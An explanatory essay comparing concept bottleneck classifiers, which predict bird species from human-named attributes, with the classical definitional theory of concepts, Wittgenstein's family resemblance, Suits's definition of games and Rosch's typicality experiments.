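# The Classical Theory of Concepts and Attribute-Based Concept Bottleneck Models

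## What are concept bottleneck models and the classical theory of concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that first predicts which properties an input such as a photograph has, from a list that people have named beforehand, such as "black wing" or "orange bill". It then predicts a category, such as a species of bird, from those predictions alone. The classical theory of concepts is the far older philosophical view that a concept is a definition made up of features that every member of the category has and that together suffice for membership.

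A concept bottleneck model that sorts birds by a list of yes-or-no properties seems at first to apply definitions, as the classical theory says people do. If it does, the well-known objections to definitions also count against the model. Whether it does depends on how the model works and what the theory claims.

### From a photograph to a species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and notation. The input x, here the pixels of an image, goes into a function g, which returns k numbers, one for each attribute. An attribute is one of the human-named properties. A second function f, the final layer, turns the k numbers into a category. The prediction is therefore

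ŷ = f(g(x))

where the hat marks a predicted value as opposed to a true one. The function g is typically a large neural network whose inner workings are hard to read, while f is usually simple. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle*, surveyed more than 100 papers on these models and found that linear final layers, which compute a weighted sum of the attribute scores for each category, are by far the most popular.

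The bottleneck is the restriction that the k numbers are the only information f receives about the image. Two photographs with identical scores must therefore get the same category, however different the birds look. Knab and colleagues state the underlying assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the attributes are known, the image provides no further information about the category. This is weaker than requiring the attributes to define the category, because it would still hold if they determined only the probabilities of three similar gull species and not which species the bird was.

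Koh and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than its name, to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals. Neural networks that predict the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate than those systems. Koh and colleagues convert such a network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one attribute.

Much of the later research relies on one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call it the standard visual benchmark for these models. Caltech, which hosts the collection, lists 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 binary attributes for each photograph. The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, divides the attributes into 28 groups; the group for belly colour, for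 example, contains 15 attributes. Researchers normally use only the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept after a majority vote within each species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses them.

Take, then, a photograph of a crested auklet, a dark seabird with an orange bill and white eyes. The function g returns 112 scores. Four of them are enough to show the mechanism, with invented numbers and two candidate species:

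| Attribute | Score from g | Weight for American crow | Weight for crested auklet | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black wing | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| black bill | 0.7 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| orange bill | 0.2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| white eye | 0.6 | −1 | 2 | 0.6 |

A linear final layer multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products. The crow gets 1.8 + 2.1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 2.7 and the auklet 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.3, so the model outputs "American crow". Anyone looking at the photograph can see that the model got the bill wrong. An intervention replaces a predicted attribute value with a corrected one and recomputes the category, without retraining the model or running g again. With "black bill" set to 0 and "orange bill" set to 1, the crow's total falls to −1.8 and the auklet's rises to 5.1, so the model outputs the right species.

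Not every correction changes the prediction. *V-CEM* (De Santis et al., 2025) says only that correcting a misclassified "red breast" may alter it. In the invented example, raising "white eye" from 0.6 to 1 without correcting the bill would still leave the crow ahead, by 2.3 to 2.1. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a variant whose final step is a language model. In its example with the same bird, a user enters a white eye and an orange-red bill, and the system answers "crested auklet".

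Koh and colleagues tested interventions by simulation, using the dataset's own labels in place of a human expert's corrections. On CUB they corrected attributes one group at a time, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, chosen in random order. They also tested interventions on knee x-rays, where the category is a four-level grade of arthritis severity and the ten attributes are graded findings such as bone spurs. Correcting two attributes reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

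### Training schemes and attribute scores

Koh and colleagues compared the three usual ways to train the two functions. In independent training, g learns from images and attribute labels while f learns separately from the true attribute labels, so f receives g's imperfect scores only when the finished model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the category error plus the attribute error weighted by a number λ.

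On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the test photographs and the joint model about 20%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network with no attribute training. All three bottleneck models predicted the attributes with an error of about 3%. The joint model does better than the other two because the category also shapes its attribute scores during training, but this influence can be too strong. When λ was very small in the x-ray task, replacing the predicted attributes with the true ones made the final grade slightly less accurate. That model's attribute scores no longer corresponded well to the findings they were named after.

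Models also differ in whether f receives hard or soft scores. A hard score is either 0 or 1, and a soft score may lie anywhere between them. For each attribute, g usually computes an unrestricted number ℓ, the logit, which the logistic function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls the score soft if this probability is used directly and hard if a threshold first converts it to 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard model as one whose final layer accepts only binary values at test time.

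*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a soft score as a measure of confidence that the attribute is present. It also shows that soft scores can carry information beyond the named attributes, a problem known as leakage. Knab and colleagues say that an intermediate score can also mean the attribute is partly present, and they found continuous scores in most of the models they surveyed.

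The meaning of "soft" varies somewhat, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) applies it to both logits and probabilities. In the sequential and joint bird models of 2020, f received the raw logits, which have no upper or lower limit, so an intervention cannot simply replace a logit with 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present attribute and to the 5th percentile for an absent one.

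Even when a model's scores on CUB are soft, the model has learned them from labels of 0 and 1.

### Concepts as definitions

The other half of the comparison goes back at least to Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks what all pious acts have in common and turns down lists of examples as an answer. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, date the first serious challenges to the theory to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. In their formulation, most concepts encode necessary and sufficient conditions for their own application. As a schema:

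x is a C if and only if x has F1 and F2 and … and Fn.

Smith and Medin, in *The Classical View* (1981), define a square by four features: it is a closed figure, it has four sides, its sides are equal in length, and its angles are equal. Each feature is necessary, because every square has it. The four are also jointly sufficient, because anything that has all of them is a square. Without equal angles, the definition would include every rhombus, and without equal sides, it would include every rectangle. The standard example from ordinary language is "bachelor", with the features unmarried, male and adult. A married man is not a bachelor because he lacks one of these features, even though he has the other two.

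The schema joins features with "and". *The Classical View* rules out concepts of the form "either these features or those", because two members might then have nothing in common, and a feature that some members lack is not necessary. The usual proposed exception is a strike in baseball, which may be called or swinging. Smith and Medin attribute two further assumptions to the theory. The first is that a single description covers the whole class, with no separate descriptions for particular members. The second is that narrower concepts include the features of the broader concepts above them. For example, if birds are by definition animate and feathered, so are robins, which need some further feature to distinguish them from other birds.

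Much of the theory's appeal lay in using a concept's definition to explain learning, categorisation and reference. On this theory, a person learns a concept by putting its features together. Laurence and Margolis cite the linguist Eve Clark's proposal that a child first understands "brother" as "male" and "not adult", then later drops the restriction to the young and adds that a brother is a sibling. To categorise something, a person checks it for the concept's features, so judging whether something is a chair means checking for a seat, a back, legs and so on. The definition also fixes reference, the relation between a concept and the things it is about, because the concept applies to exactly the things that satisfy it. Someone who takes a bat for a bird is therefore mistaken if the bat does not meet the conditions for being a bird.

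The features in a definition, such as "unmarried", may have definitions of their own, but some features must be left undefined. Laurence and Margolis note that classical theorists traditionally took these to be sensory. In 1690, for example, John Locke described the idea of gold as a combination of yellowness, great weight, ductility and a few other such qualities. Many later defenders still required definitions but no longer required that everything reduce to sensation.

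### Necessity and regularity

A definition must hold in all possible cases, not just actual ones. Smith and Medin give the example of a world where no bachelor wears a wedding ring. "Wears no wedding ring" would then be true of all bachelors, as "unmarried" is, and would predict just as well. It would still not be part of what a bachelor is, because a bachelor could put on a ring and remain a bachelor. For the same reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* tests a proposed definition against possible counterexamples as well as actual ones. "A red four-sided regular figure" fails as a definition of a square even if every actual square is red, because a blue square is possible.

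A dataset can only contain actual cases. If every American crow in CUB had black wings, a black bill and black eyes, and no other bird in the dataset had all three, the sentence "x is an American crow if and only if x has black wings, a black bill and black eyes" would be true of all 11,788 photographs. A final layer that followed it would make no mistakes on them. The sentence would still be false as a definition, because an albino American crow lacks these features and is still an American crow. Training rewards a model for matching the photographs in the dataset, and it cannot distinguish features that crows must have from features that the photographed crows happen to share. A perfect score would therefore not show that the model had found a definition, or that one exists.

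Interventions do not show which attributes a kind must have. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing in the world. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis so regularly that the final layer can use it to predict the arthritis grade, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis. They are distinguishing correlation from cause, whereas the classical theorist distinguishes what happens to be true of a kind from what must be true of it. On either distinction, a large weight in the final layer is evidence only of a regularity.

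### Two uses of the word "concept"

In the machine-learning papers, a "concept" is an attribute, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur". The species or disease grade is usually called the "class", "label" or "target" instead. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that definitions of "concept" vary even within the field, from high-level features that matter to a model's decision, to anything that natural language can describe (such as "ear" or "fluffy"), to the logical predicates of symbolic AI.

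Philosophers and psychologists use the word "concept" more broadly. Their stock examples include "bird", "robin" and "chair", which would be categories in a bottleneck model. They would also count the attributes as concepts. Laurence and Margolis treat "black cat" as a complex concept made up of "black" and "cat", and "black wing" has the same form. Both layers of a bird classifier therefore use concepts in the philosophical sense, and the question about definitions arises for each layer.

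For the categories, the question is whether there is a list of attributes that every American crow must have and that only an American crow could have in full. A species might be definable in other terms, such as ancestry, but not in terms of the 112 attributes available to the final layer. For the attributes, the question is whether "black wing" has conditions that settle when it applies. The label format suggests that it does, since an annotator must enter a 1 or a 0. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers require a classical definition to determine, for every possible thing, whether it definitely falls under the concept or definitely does not.

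Whether a category has a definition is a separate question from whether its attributes have definitions. In Locke's picture of gold, "gold" has a definition but "yellow" does not, because it is one of the simple elements from which definitions start. A bottleneck model could be classical in the same way, with species defined by colours that are themselves undefined. An attribute can also have an exact definition, as "four-sided" does, and still be only one clue among many to a category that has no definition.

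## Does Wittgenstein's family resemblance show that concepts lack definitions?

The best-known argument that an ordinary word need not have a definition comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose example is the word "game". His discussion begins in section 65 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where an imagined critic complains that he has talked about all sorts of "language-games", activities in which people use words, without saying what is essential to language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that the things we call language have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for them all. Instead, they are related in many different ways, and he turns to games to explain how.

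### The survey of games

In section 66, Wittgenstein asks the reader to consider board games, card games, ball games and athletic games without assuming that they must share something because they share a name. He tells the reader, "don't think, but look!" As one moves from group to group, some similarities disappear and others take their place. He asks whether all games are entertaining, and suggests comparing chess with noughts and crosses. Patience, a card game for one, has no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both require skill, but of different kinds. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but have few of the other features.

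Wittgenstein concludes that games are connected by a network of overlapping similarities. He calls these family resemblances, after the way relatives resemble one another in build, eye colour, gait or temperament. Shawver illustrates this in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* with four members of a family. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob have the same ears, and Al and Bob have the same smile, but Jack and Elmer share none of these features.

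Wittgenstein says that the kinds of number also form a family. We call a new kind of thing a number because it is directly related to some things we already call numbers, and through them indirectly related to the rest. He compares this to spinning a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from any one fibre running its whole length.

Wittgenstein answers two attempts to define "game" by a disjunction. The first says that all games have in common the disjunction of their shared properties, since every game has at least one of them. In section 67, he replies that this is only playing with a word, like saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. The second treats "game" as a sum of narrower concepts, just as "number" might mean "cardinal number or rational number or real number", and so on. He replies that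 one can give a word rigid boundaries in this way, but that people use "game" without any. Tennis likewise has rules, but none for how high a player may throw the ball.

Sections 69 to 71 defend the use of such a word. To explain what a game is, we would describe some games and add that these and similar things are games. Wittgenstein holds that this doesn't show we are ignorant of the concept's boundaries, because nobody has drawn any. We can draw one for a special purpose, but the word is usable without it, just as people could measure in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to a region and held that a region without clear boundaries is not a region at all. Wittgenstein responds with the example of someone in a city square who points and tells a companion, "Stay roughly here." The instruction is useful even though the speaker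 draws no line.

### Not found, not there, not needed

These sections contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that nobody who looks over the games finds a common feature that explains why they are all called games, that there is no such feature, and that people do not need one to use the word "game".

Wittgenstein's survey supports the claim that nobody has found a common feature, at least among the handful he considers. Concluding that none exists requires assuming that a thorough search would have found one. Margolis and Laurence (2003) give a broader version of this inference in *Concepts*, writing that more than two thousand years of philosophical analysis have produced few, if any, successful definitions of concepts.

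Margolis and Laurence's main example of a failed definition is that of knowledge as justified true belief. Henry watches McEnroe beat Connors in a televised tennis final and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The broadcast is a recording of last year's final, but McEnroe has just beaten Connors again. Henry's belief is true and justified, yet few people would say that he knows it. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is difficult, because the Pope is an unmarried man but does not seem to be a bachelor. Margolis and Laurence mention the reply that definitions may be tacit, meaning that people use them without being able to state them. They also report a general feeling that definitions are hard to find because there are none. That is a reasonable explanation for the long record of failed definitions, but the record does not prove it. This argument draws on many concepts,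 whereas Wittgenstein's survey covers one.

Speakers might not need a common feature to apply a word, even if the things it applies to share one. Margolis and Laurence point out that a substance is gold because of its atomic number, but people who know nothing of atomic numbers can still have the concept of gold. If "game" is similar, a philosopher might one day find a feature that all games share, but it would not be what people had relied on when they used the word. The fact that they had not relied on it would still damage the classical theory's account of learning and categorisation.

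A defender can answer that speakers had been relying on the definition tacitly. In section 76, Wittgenstein says he could not acknowledge a sharp boundary someone else drew around "game" as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. He is reporting what he finds when he reflects on his own use of the word. Reflection would not be expected to reveal a tacit definition, so his report is weak evidence against one.

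A concept with a blurred boundary can still have a definition. "Bachelor" is defined as an unmarried adult man, and because "adult" has no sharp lower age limit, neither does "bachelor". Blurred boundaries are an objection only to stricter versions of the classical theory, which require a definition to settle every possible case.

### Overlapping attributes in a table

The overlapping similarities between games can be written as a table of binary attributes, like the labels in the bird dataset. The games below come from Wittgenstein's survey, but the attributes and values are simplified for illustration.

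| Game | Can be won or lost | Has an opponent | Uses a ball | Involves vigorous movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patience | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| throwing a ball at a wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| singing and dancing game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each game shares at least one attribute with the game in the next row, but patience has none in common with the singing and dancing game. A classical definition would need one or more attributes that every game has, and every non-game would have to lack at least one of them. Every column contains a 0, so none of these four attributes belongs to every game, and they cannot supply a definition.

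The table does not rule out a fifth attribute with a 1 for every game and a 0 for everything else. Some attributes, such as "is an activity", are true of every game but also of other things, such as cooking. The game researcher Jesper Juul remarks in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game* that members of a family usually share some traits, such as being carbon-based lifeforms. Wittgenstein can accept this, because he denies only that games share a feature that is our reason for calling them games. Shared traits like these show that a category can have necessary features and still lack a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "neoclassical" for the view that all complex concepts have necessary conditions, but not all have sufficient ones.

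All five games in the table satisfy the disjunctive condition "can be won or lost, or involves vigorous movement", but so do lawsuits and digging a ditch. A narrower disjunction would list the five games' rows and count something as a game only if its row matches one of them. Such a list perfectly separates the members of any finite collection from non-members, provided that no non-member has the same row as a member. It would work equally well for a random assortment of objects, so its success does not show that the members belong together.

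The two disjunctions can also classify new cases differently. Tug-of-war can be won or lost, has an opponent, uses no ball and involves vigorous movement, a combination that none of the five games has. The exact list therefore excludes it and the broader condition includes it, although both fit the original five. Someone who has learned that "these and similar things" are games has a reason to count tug-of-war as a game, but the exact list gives no such reason.

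Wittgenstein is therefore right that a disjunction is not a common feature in the sense that matters, and the classical theory in its usual form also rejects disjunctive definitions. But his dismissal does not rule out a disjunction that states exactly which things belong to a category. Such a disjunction can often be given for a closed set of items, whether or not a particular kind of final layer can apply it.

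The lawsuit raises a further problem because its row in the table is the same as the one for chess. Both can be won or lost and have an opponent, but neither uses a ball or involves vigorous movement. No rule using only these four attributes, however complicated, can count chess as a game and exclude the lawsuit, just as a final layer cannot separate two photographs with identical scores. The table must leave out whatever distinguishes chess from a lawsuit.

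### Features that cannot be seen

Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, argues that Wittgenstein left out something of this sort. Suppose you see someone shuffling cards, arranging them in piles and turning them over. You ask which kind of patience he is playing, and he says he is telling fortunes. However closely his movements resemble patience, you cannot insist that he is playing a game. A wrestling match and an angry fight between two boys may also look much alike, but only the match is a game.

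Mandelbaum finds the same gap in the comparison with families. Three people in a set of photographs may all have round heads, deep-set eyes and dark curly hair, but they don't literally have a family resemblance unless they are related. Members of a family share an ancestry, which the photographs don't show. Games might likewise share a purpose that isn't in any rule book. Mandelbaum suggests the capacity to be of absorbing, non-practical interest to players or spectators. He argues that anyone looking for a common feature should also consider relations, origins and intentions, but he doesn't claim that games must have one.

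"Grandmother" has a definition, "mother of a parent", which is a relation to other people. Margolis and Laurence note that some grandmothers lack the typical grey hair, wrinkles and glasses, and that some women who have them are not grandmothers. A concept can therefore have a definition even when a table of visible features would show only overlapping similarities.

Mandelbaum's argument gives less reason to conclude that games have no common feature just because Wittgenstein did not see one, but it does not supply a definition. Novels and stamp collections can also be of absorbing, non-practical interest, so having such interest is at most a necessary condition for being a game. Mandelbaum also overstates how narrowly Wittgenstein looked. Wittgenstein considered whether games are entertaining, which depends on their effect on people as well as on their rules. Ancestry does not give families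 a sharp boundary either, because Mandelbaum requires kinship "of a certain degree of proximity", which leaves it unclear how distant a cousin may be.

Scholars also disagree about whether resemblance was ever supposed to decide what counts as a game. *Family resemblances and criteria* says that both sympathetic and hostile readers have taken Wittgenstein to mean that games form a family because they resemble one another. It points out that this reverses the usual order, in which people first belong to a family and then resemble their relatives. It notes that a father passes on his name even to a son who is quite unlike him. Section 65 of the *Investigations* gives the common reading some support, though, because it says that we call various things "languages" on account of their affinities. Those affinities could include historical connections, such as the descent of one game from another.

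*Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'* describes a turn in the philosophy of art in the 1960s towards definitions based on relations. Many philosophers believe this turn answered Wittgenstein, but the essay argues against that consensus.

A definition of a bird species by its ancestry would also be relational, and the visible attributes of its members could still overlap in the way Wittgenstein describes.

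### Suits's definition of playing a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits went further than Mandelbaum and proposed a full definition of a game, which relies on the player's reasons as well as the rules. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) arrived at it by testing simpler proposals against counterexamples.

Suits first considers the idea that players deliberately choose inefficient means. Golf seems to fit, since someone who only wanted a ball in a hole would not stand several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. But a golfer's aim is to get the ball into the hole in as few strokes as possible, and she pursues that aim as efficiently as she can. Suits then considers the idea that a game's rules are inseparable from its goal, because a cheater has not really won. He objects that moral rules can work the same way. Someone who wants to save the sleeping Professor Snooze from a murderer,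 but only without killing anyone, has a rule built into his goal and is not playing a game.

Suits gives two examples against the suggestion that players are never ultimately committed to the rules and can always stop. A racing driver runs over a child because leaving the track would disqualify him, and a golfer named George neglects his wife and six children to the point of destitution. Both men behave appallingly, but they are still playing.

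What matters, Suits concludes, is that the rules limit the available means and that players accept the limit for a particular reason. On his definition, people play a game when:

- they aim at a specific state of affairs;
- they use only the means that specific rules permit;
- those rules leave them fewer means than they would otherwise have;
- their only reason for accepting this limit is to make the activity possible.

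Suits (1973) later named this acceptance the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for game, and claimed that the formula, with this attitude included, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for playing a game. A New Statesman article (2019) quotes a shorter version, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Chess looks like a counterexample because the aim is to win, and nobody can win except by following the rules, so the rules do not seem to exclude any other means to that aim. Suits replies that chess also has the goal of reaching a position in which the opponent's king is immobilised. A player could reach such a position by a forbidden means, such as moving a knight along a diagonal, but he would not have won.

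The definition covers more of Wittgenstein's examples than one might expect. A patience player could put the cards in order faster by sorting them by hand, and a noughts and crosses player could complete a row at once by making three marks in one turn, but the rules forbid this. The definition also separates chess from the lawsuit, because litigants have reasons for following court procedure besides making litigation possible. *On the Concept of a Game* (Ellis, 2011) quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who calls Suits's conditions "perfectly persuasive" and Wittgenstein lazy for not having looked for them. Suits himself wrote that Wittgenstein's "look was fleeting, and he saw very little", in a passage quoted in Juul's *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game*.

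Children's games are harder to fit to Suits's definition. The newer translation of the *Investigations* has "singing and dancing games" where the older one, which Shawver reproduces, has "games like ring-a-ring-a-roses". In that game, children hold hands, go round in a circle, sing and fall down, and they do not seem to be aiming at any result that the rules make harder to reach. Juul recalls in *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game* that Brian Sutton-Smith once told him ring-a-ring-a-roses could count as a game because its outcome varies. But it would satisfy Suits's definition only if the children were also trying to bring about one of the outcomes under rules that restrict them. The child with the ball meets the conditions when trying for ten catches in a row from behind a line, but not when idly throwing the ball.

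Other cases suggest that the definition is too broad. Suits imagines another rescuer of Professor Snooze, who could shoot the murderer and has no moral objection to it, but decides to use only non-lethal means for no further reason. Suits accepts that this rescue is a game, just as chess is, but many English speakers would hesitate to call it one. The New Statesman article, which defends Suits, mentions a mountain climber who would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit, although people do not normally call mountaineering a game. The article concedes that the analysis does not exactly fit the English word.

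Ellis argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Johnson and Hudecki (2019), in *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of "game"*, also deny that Suits found a feature common to all games. They add that Wittgenstein opposed only the assumption that every definition must state an essence, not definitions themselves.

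Suits's defenders can dismiss the awkward cases by saying that ring-a-ring-a-roses is not really a game and that climbing a mountain really is. But then they are changing the boundaries of the word, which Wittgenstein allows anyone to do for a special purpose. In section 76 he compares a concept with sharp boundaries and a similar one with blurred ones to two pictures with patches of colour in the same places, sharp-edged in one and blurred in the other. He says their affinity is as undeniable as their difference. Arjoranta draws a related distinction between real definitions, which state what is essential to a thing, and nominal ones, which change as the surrounding discussion changes.

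Still, Suits does more than draw an arbitrary line. He identifies something important that chess, tennis and patience share and that Wittgenstein missed, so Wittgenstein was too confident that looking would reveal no common feature. The New Statesman article describes an "Aha!" moment when people recognise a unity they may have been dimly aware of. That is some evidence for a tacit definition, though the disputed cases count against it. Even if Suits's definition is right, it doesn't refute Wittgenstein's claim that people can learn the word "game" from examples without a definition.

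A successful definition of "game" would also settle the matter for only one concept. Wittgenstein never claims that all concepts work alike, and he says that one can use "number" with rigid boundaries.

### Is resemblance too cheap?

If games share no common feature, resemblance has to explain why we call some things games and not others. Robert Richman, whom Mandelbaum quotes in a note, objected that family resemblance may account for extending a word to new things but does not seem to limit the process. He called this "the Problem of Wide-Open Texture". A lawsuit resembles chess, a contract negotiation resembles a lawsuit, and a conversation resembles a negotiation, so resemblance alone would let us extend "game" to all of them and keep going.

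The objection is stronger if any respect of resemblance may count. The five games in the table and the lawsuit make six items. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill in a column of 1s and 0s for them, and each column describes a possible attribute, however artificial. When two of the items both have a 1, the other four entries can still vary freely, so every pair shares 2⁴ = 16 possible attributes. Chess therefore shares as many with the lawsuit as with tennis. With n items, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻², so counting shared attributes does not show that any two things are more alike than any others.

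If most of these columns, such as "is either chess or a lawsuit", are irrelevant to comparing games, then something other than resemblance has to determine which ones matter and how much similarity is enough.

Wittgenstein has part of an answer. He says in section 71 that a person who explains "game" by examples intends the listener to take them in a particular way. In a note to section 70, someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can rightly say that he did not mean that sort of game, even if he had not thought of dice. The purpose of the request and a shared understanding of what is suitable for children limit what counts as similar enough. This describes how people manage in practice, but it does not explain in general what makes one way of continuing from the examples correct.

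The objection therefore shows that resemblance alone does not determine what a word applies to. It does not show that everything the word applies to must share a feature, because resemblance can be limited in other ways. People might compare things only in certain respects, weigh some respects more heavily than others, and ask whether a new item is closer to the games than to the members of a rival category. Psychologists can then study resemblance empirically, as Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis did in 1975 by asking people to list the properties of a category's members.

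The attribute list and learned weights of a concept bottleneck model are limits of this kind. Richman's objection has little force against such a model, but only because people chose beforehand which similarities between birds it would use.

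## What do typical examples and borderline cases show about definitions?

Wittgenstein's argument from games rests on his own reflections on one word. In the 1970s, psychologists began asking large numbers of people about ordinary categories such as fruit and furniture. They found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, an effect called typicality. Laurence and Margolis reproduce ratings from a 1973 study by Eleanor Rosch, in which 1 marked the best examples of a fruit and 7 the worst. Apples scored 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People also categorize typical members faster and with fewer mistakes. For example, they agree more quickly that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is.

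The classical theory gives no reason to expect some examples of a concept to seem more typical than others, because everything that meets a definition meets it equally. Laurence and Margolis call typicality the most influential argument against the theory in psychology. A separate argument starts from unclear cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit. A poor example is not necessarily an unclear case, though the two are easy to confuse. A penguin, for instance, is a poor example of a bird but is still clearly a bird.

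### The attributes that members share

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of typicality in the overlapping similarities that Wittgenstein had described. They chose six categories and 20 items in each, ranging from good examples to poor ones. The furniture list ran from "chair" to "telephone", and the weapons list from "gun" to "screwdriver". Each of 400 psychology students received six items, one from each category, and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then deleted attributes that were obviously false. When an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another in the same category, the judges credited it to both.

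The researchers scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. The total measures how much an item has in common with the rest of its category. Of the five games in the earlier table, three can be won or lost, two have an opponent, two use a ball and three involve vigorous movement. Tennis has all four attributes and scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10, while chess scores 3 + 2 = 5 and patience only 3. Tennis should therefore seem a better example of a game than patience.

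Tennis scores high here partly because it has more attributes than the other games. In the experiment, the items in a category had roughly equal numbers of attributes, and the good examples scored higher because more of the other items shared each of their attributes.

Rosch and Mervis ranked the items twice, once by this total and once by typicality ratings that other people had given earlier. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. They also counted the attributes that the five most typical items had in common, and did the same for the five least typical.

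| Category | Agreement between the two rankings | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The scoring increases an attribute's weight by the same amount when the number of items that have it rises from one to two as when it rises from 18 to 19. People may not weigh attributes this way, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the logarithm of each score, and the correlations hardly changed.

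In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Three of those four attributes also applied to many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of bread. People who heard about this result generally insisted that the members must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear the category name, and these do have a lot in common. They think this illusion may be why definitions seem so reasonable.

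A correlation does not show that shared attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also taught people artificial categories of letter strings, in which they could control the overlap. People learned strings more easily, identified them faster and judged them more typical when the strings had more in common with the rest of their category and less with rival categories.

The near absence of common attributes is more direct evidence against definitions than the typicality ratings are. But the researchers deliberately included poor examples, and a definition of furniture does not have to cover telephones if telephones are not furniture. People also leave out attributes that seem too obvious to mention. Laurence and Margolis point out that nobody lists "is an object" as an attribute of birds.

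The six categories are also unusually broad. When Rosch and Mervis showed people pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, 15 of each, many more attributes were shared by all members of a category. Categories narrower than these are harder to tell apart. For example, a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with a living-room chair. A bird species might therefore have many necessary features, but it could still be hard to find a combination that excludes similar species.

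Rosch and Mervis say that their principle of family resemblance applies to categories whether or not they have formal criteria for membership. Laurence and Margolis quote a bolder claim from the end of the same paper, that the study is "an empirical confirmation" of Wittgenstein's argument that such criteria are unnecessary. The experiments support the more cautious claim better, because they show that overlap predicts typicality, which could also be true of a category that has a definition.

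### Typical odd numbers

That possibility is easy to test with odd numbers, because nobody disputes their definition. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. Every odd number meets this condition equally well, and no other number meets it.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's experiments with four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was, and they gave graded ratings in all eight categories. Educated adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a "better" even number than 798. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a good example, again in both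 kinds of category.

People might have given graded ratings because they believed that some numbers are more odd than others. The third experiment tested this by having a new group first judge whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. They judged "odd number" and the similar categories to be well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them.

The argument from typicality assumes that a concept with a definition would not produce graded ratings. "Odd number" is a counterexample, because it has a definition and people still rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. If people give graded ratings whether or not a category has a definition, we cannot use the ratings to determine whether it has one. The same applies to differences in response time.

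This result does not show that "fruit" has a definition. It also does not explain why so few attributes are common to all 20 fruits or all 20 weapons, and that scarcity remains evidence against definitions of those categories. The result does not help the classical theory explain typicality either. Both 400 and 798 are divisible by 2, so something other than the definition must help explain why 400 seems a better even number.

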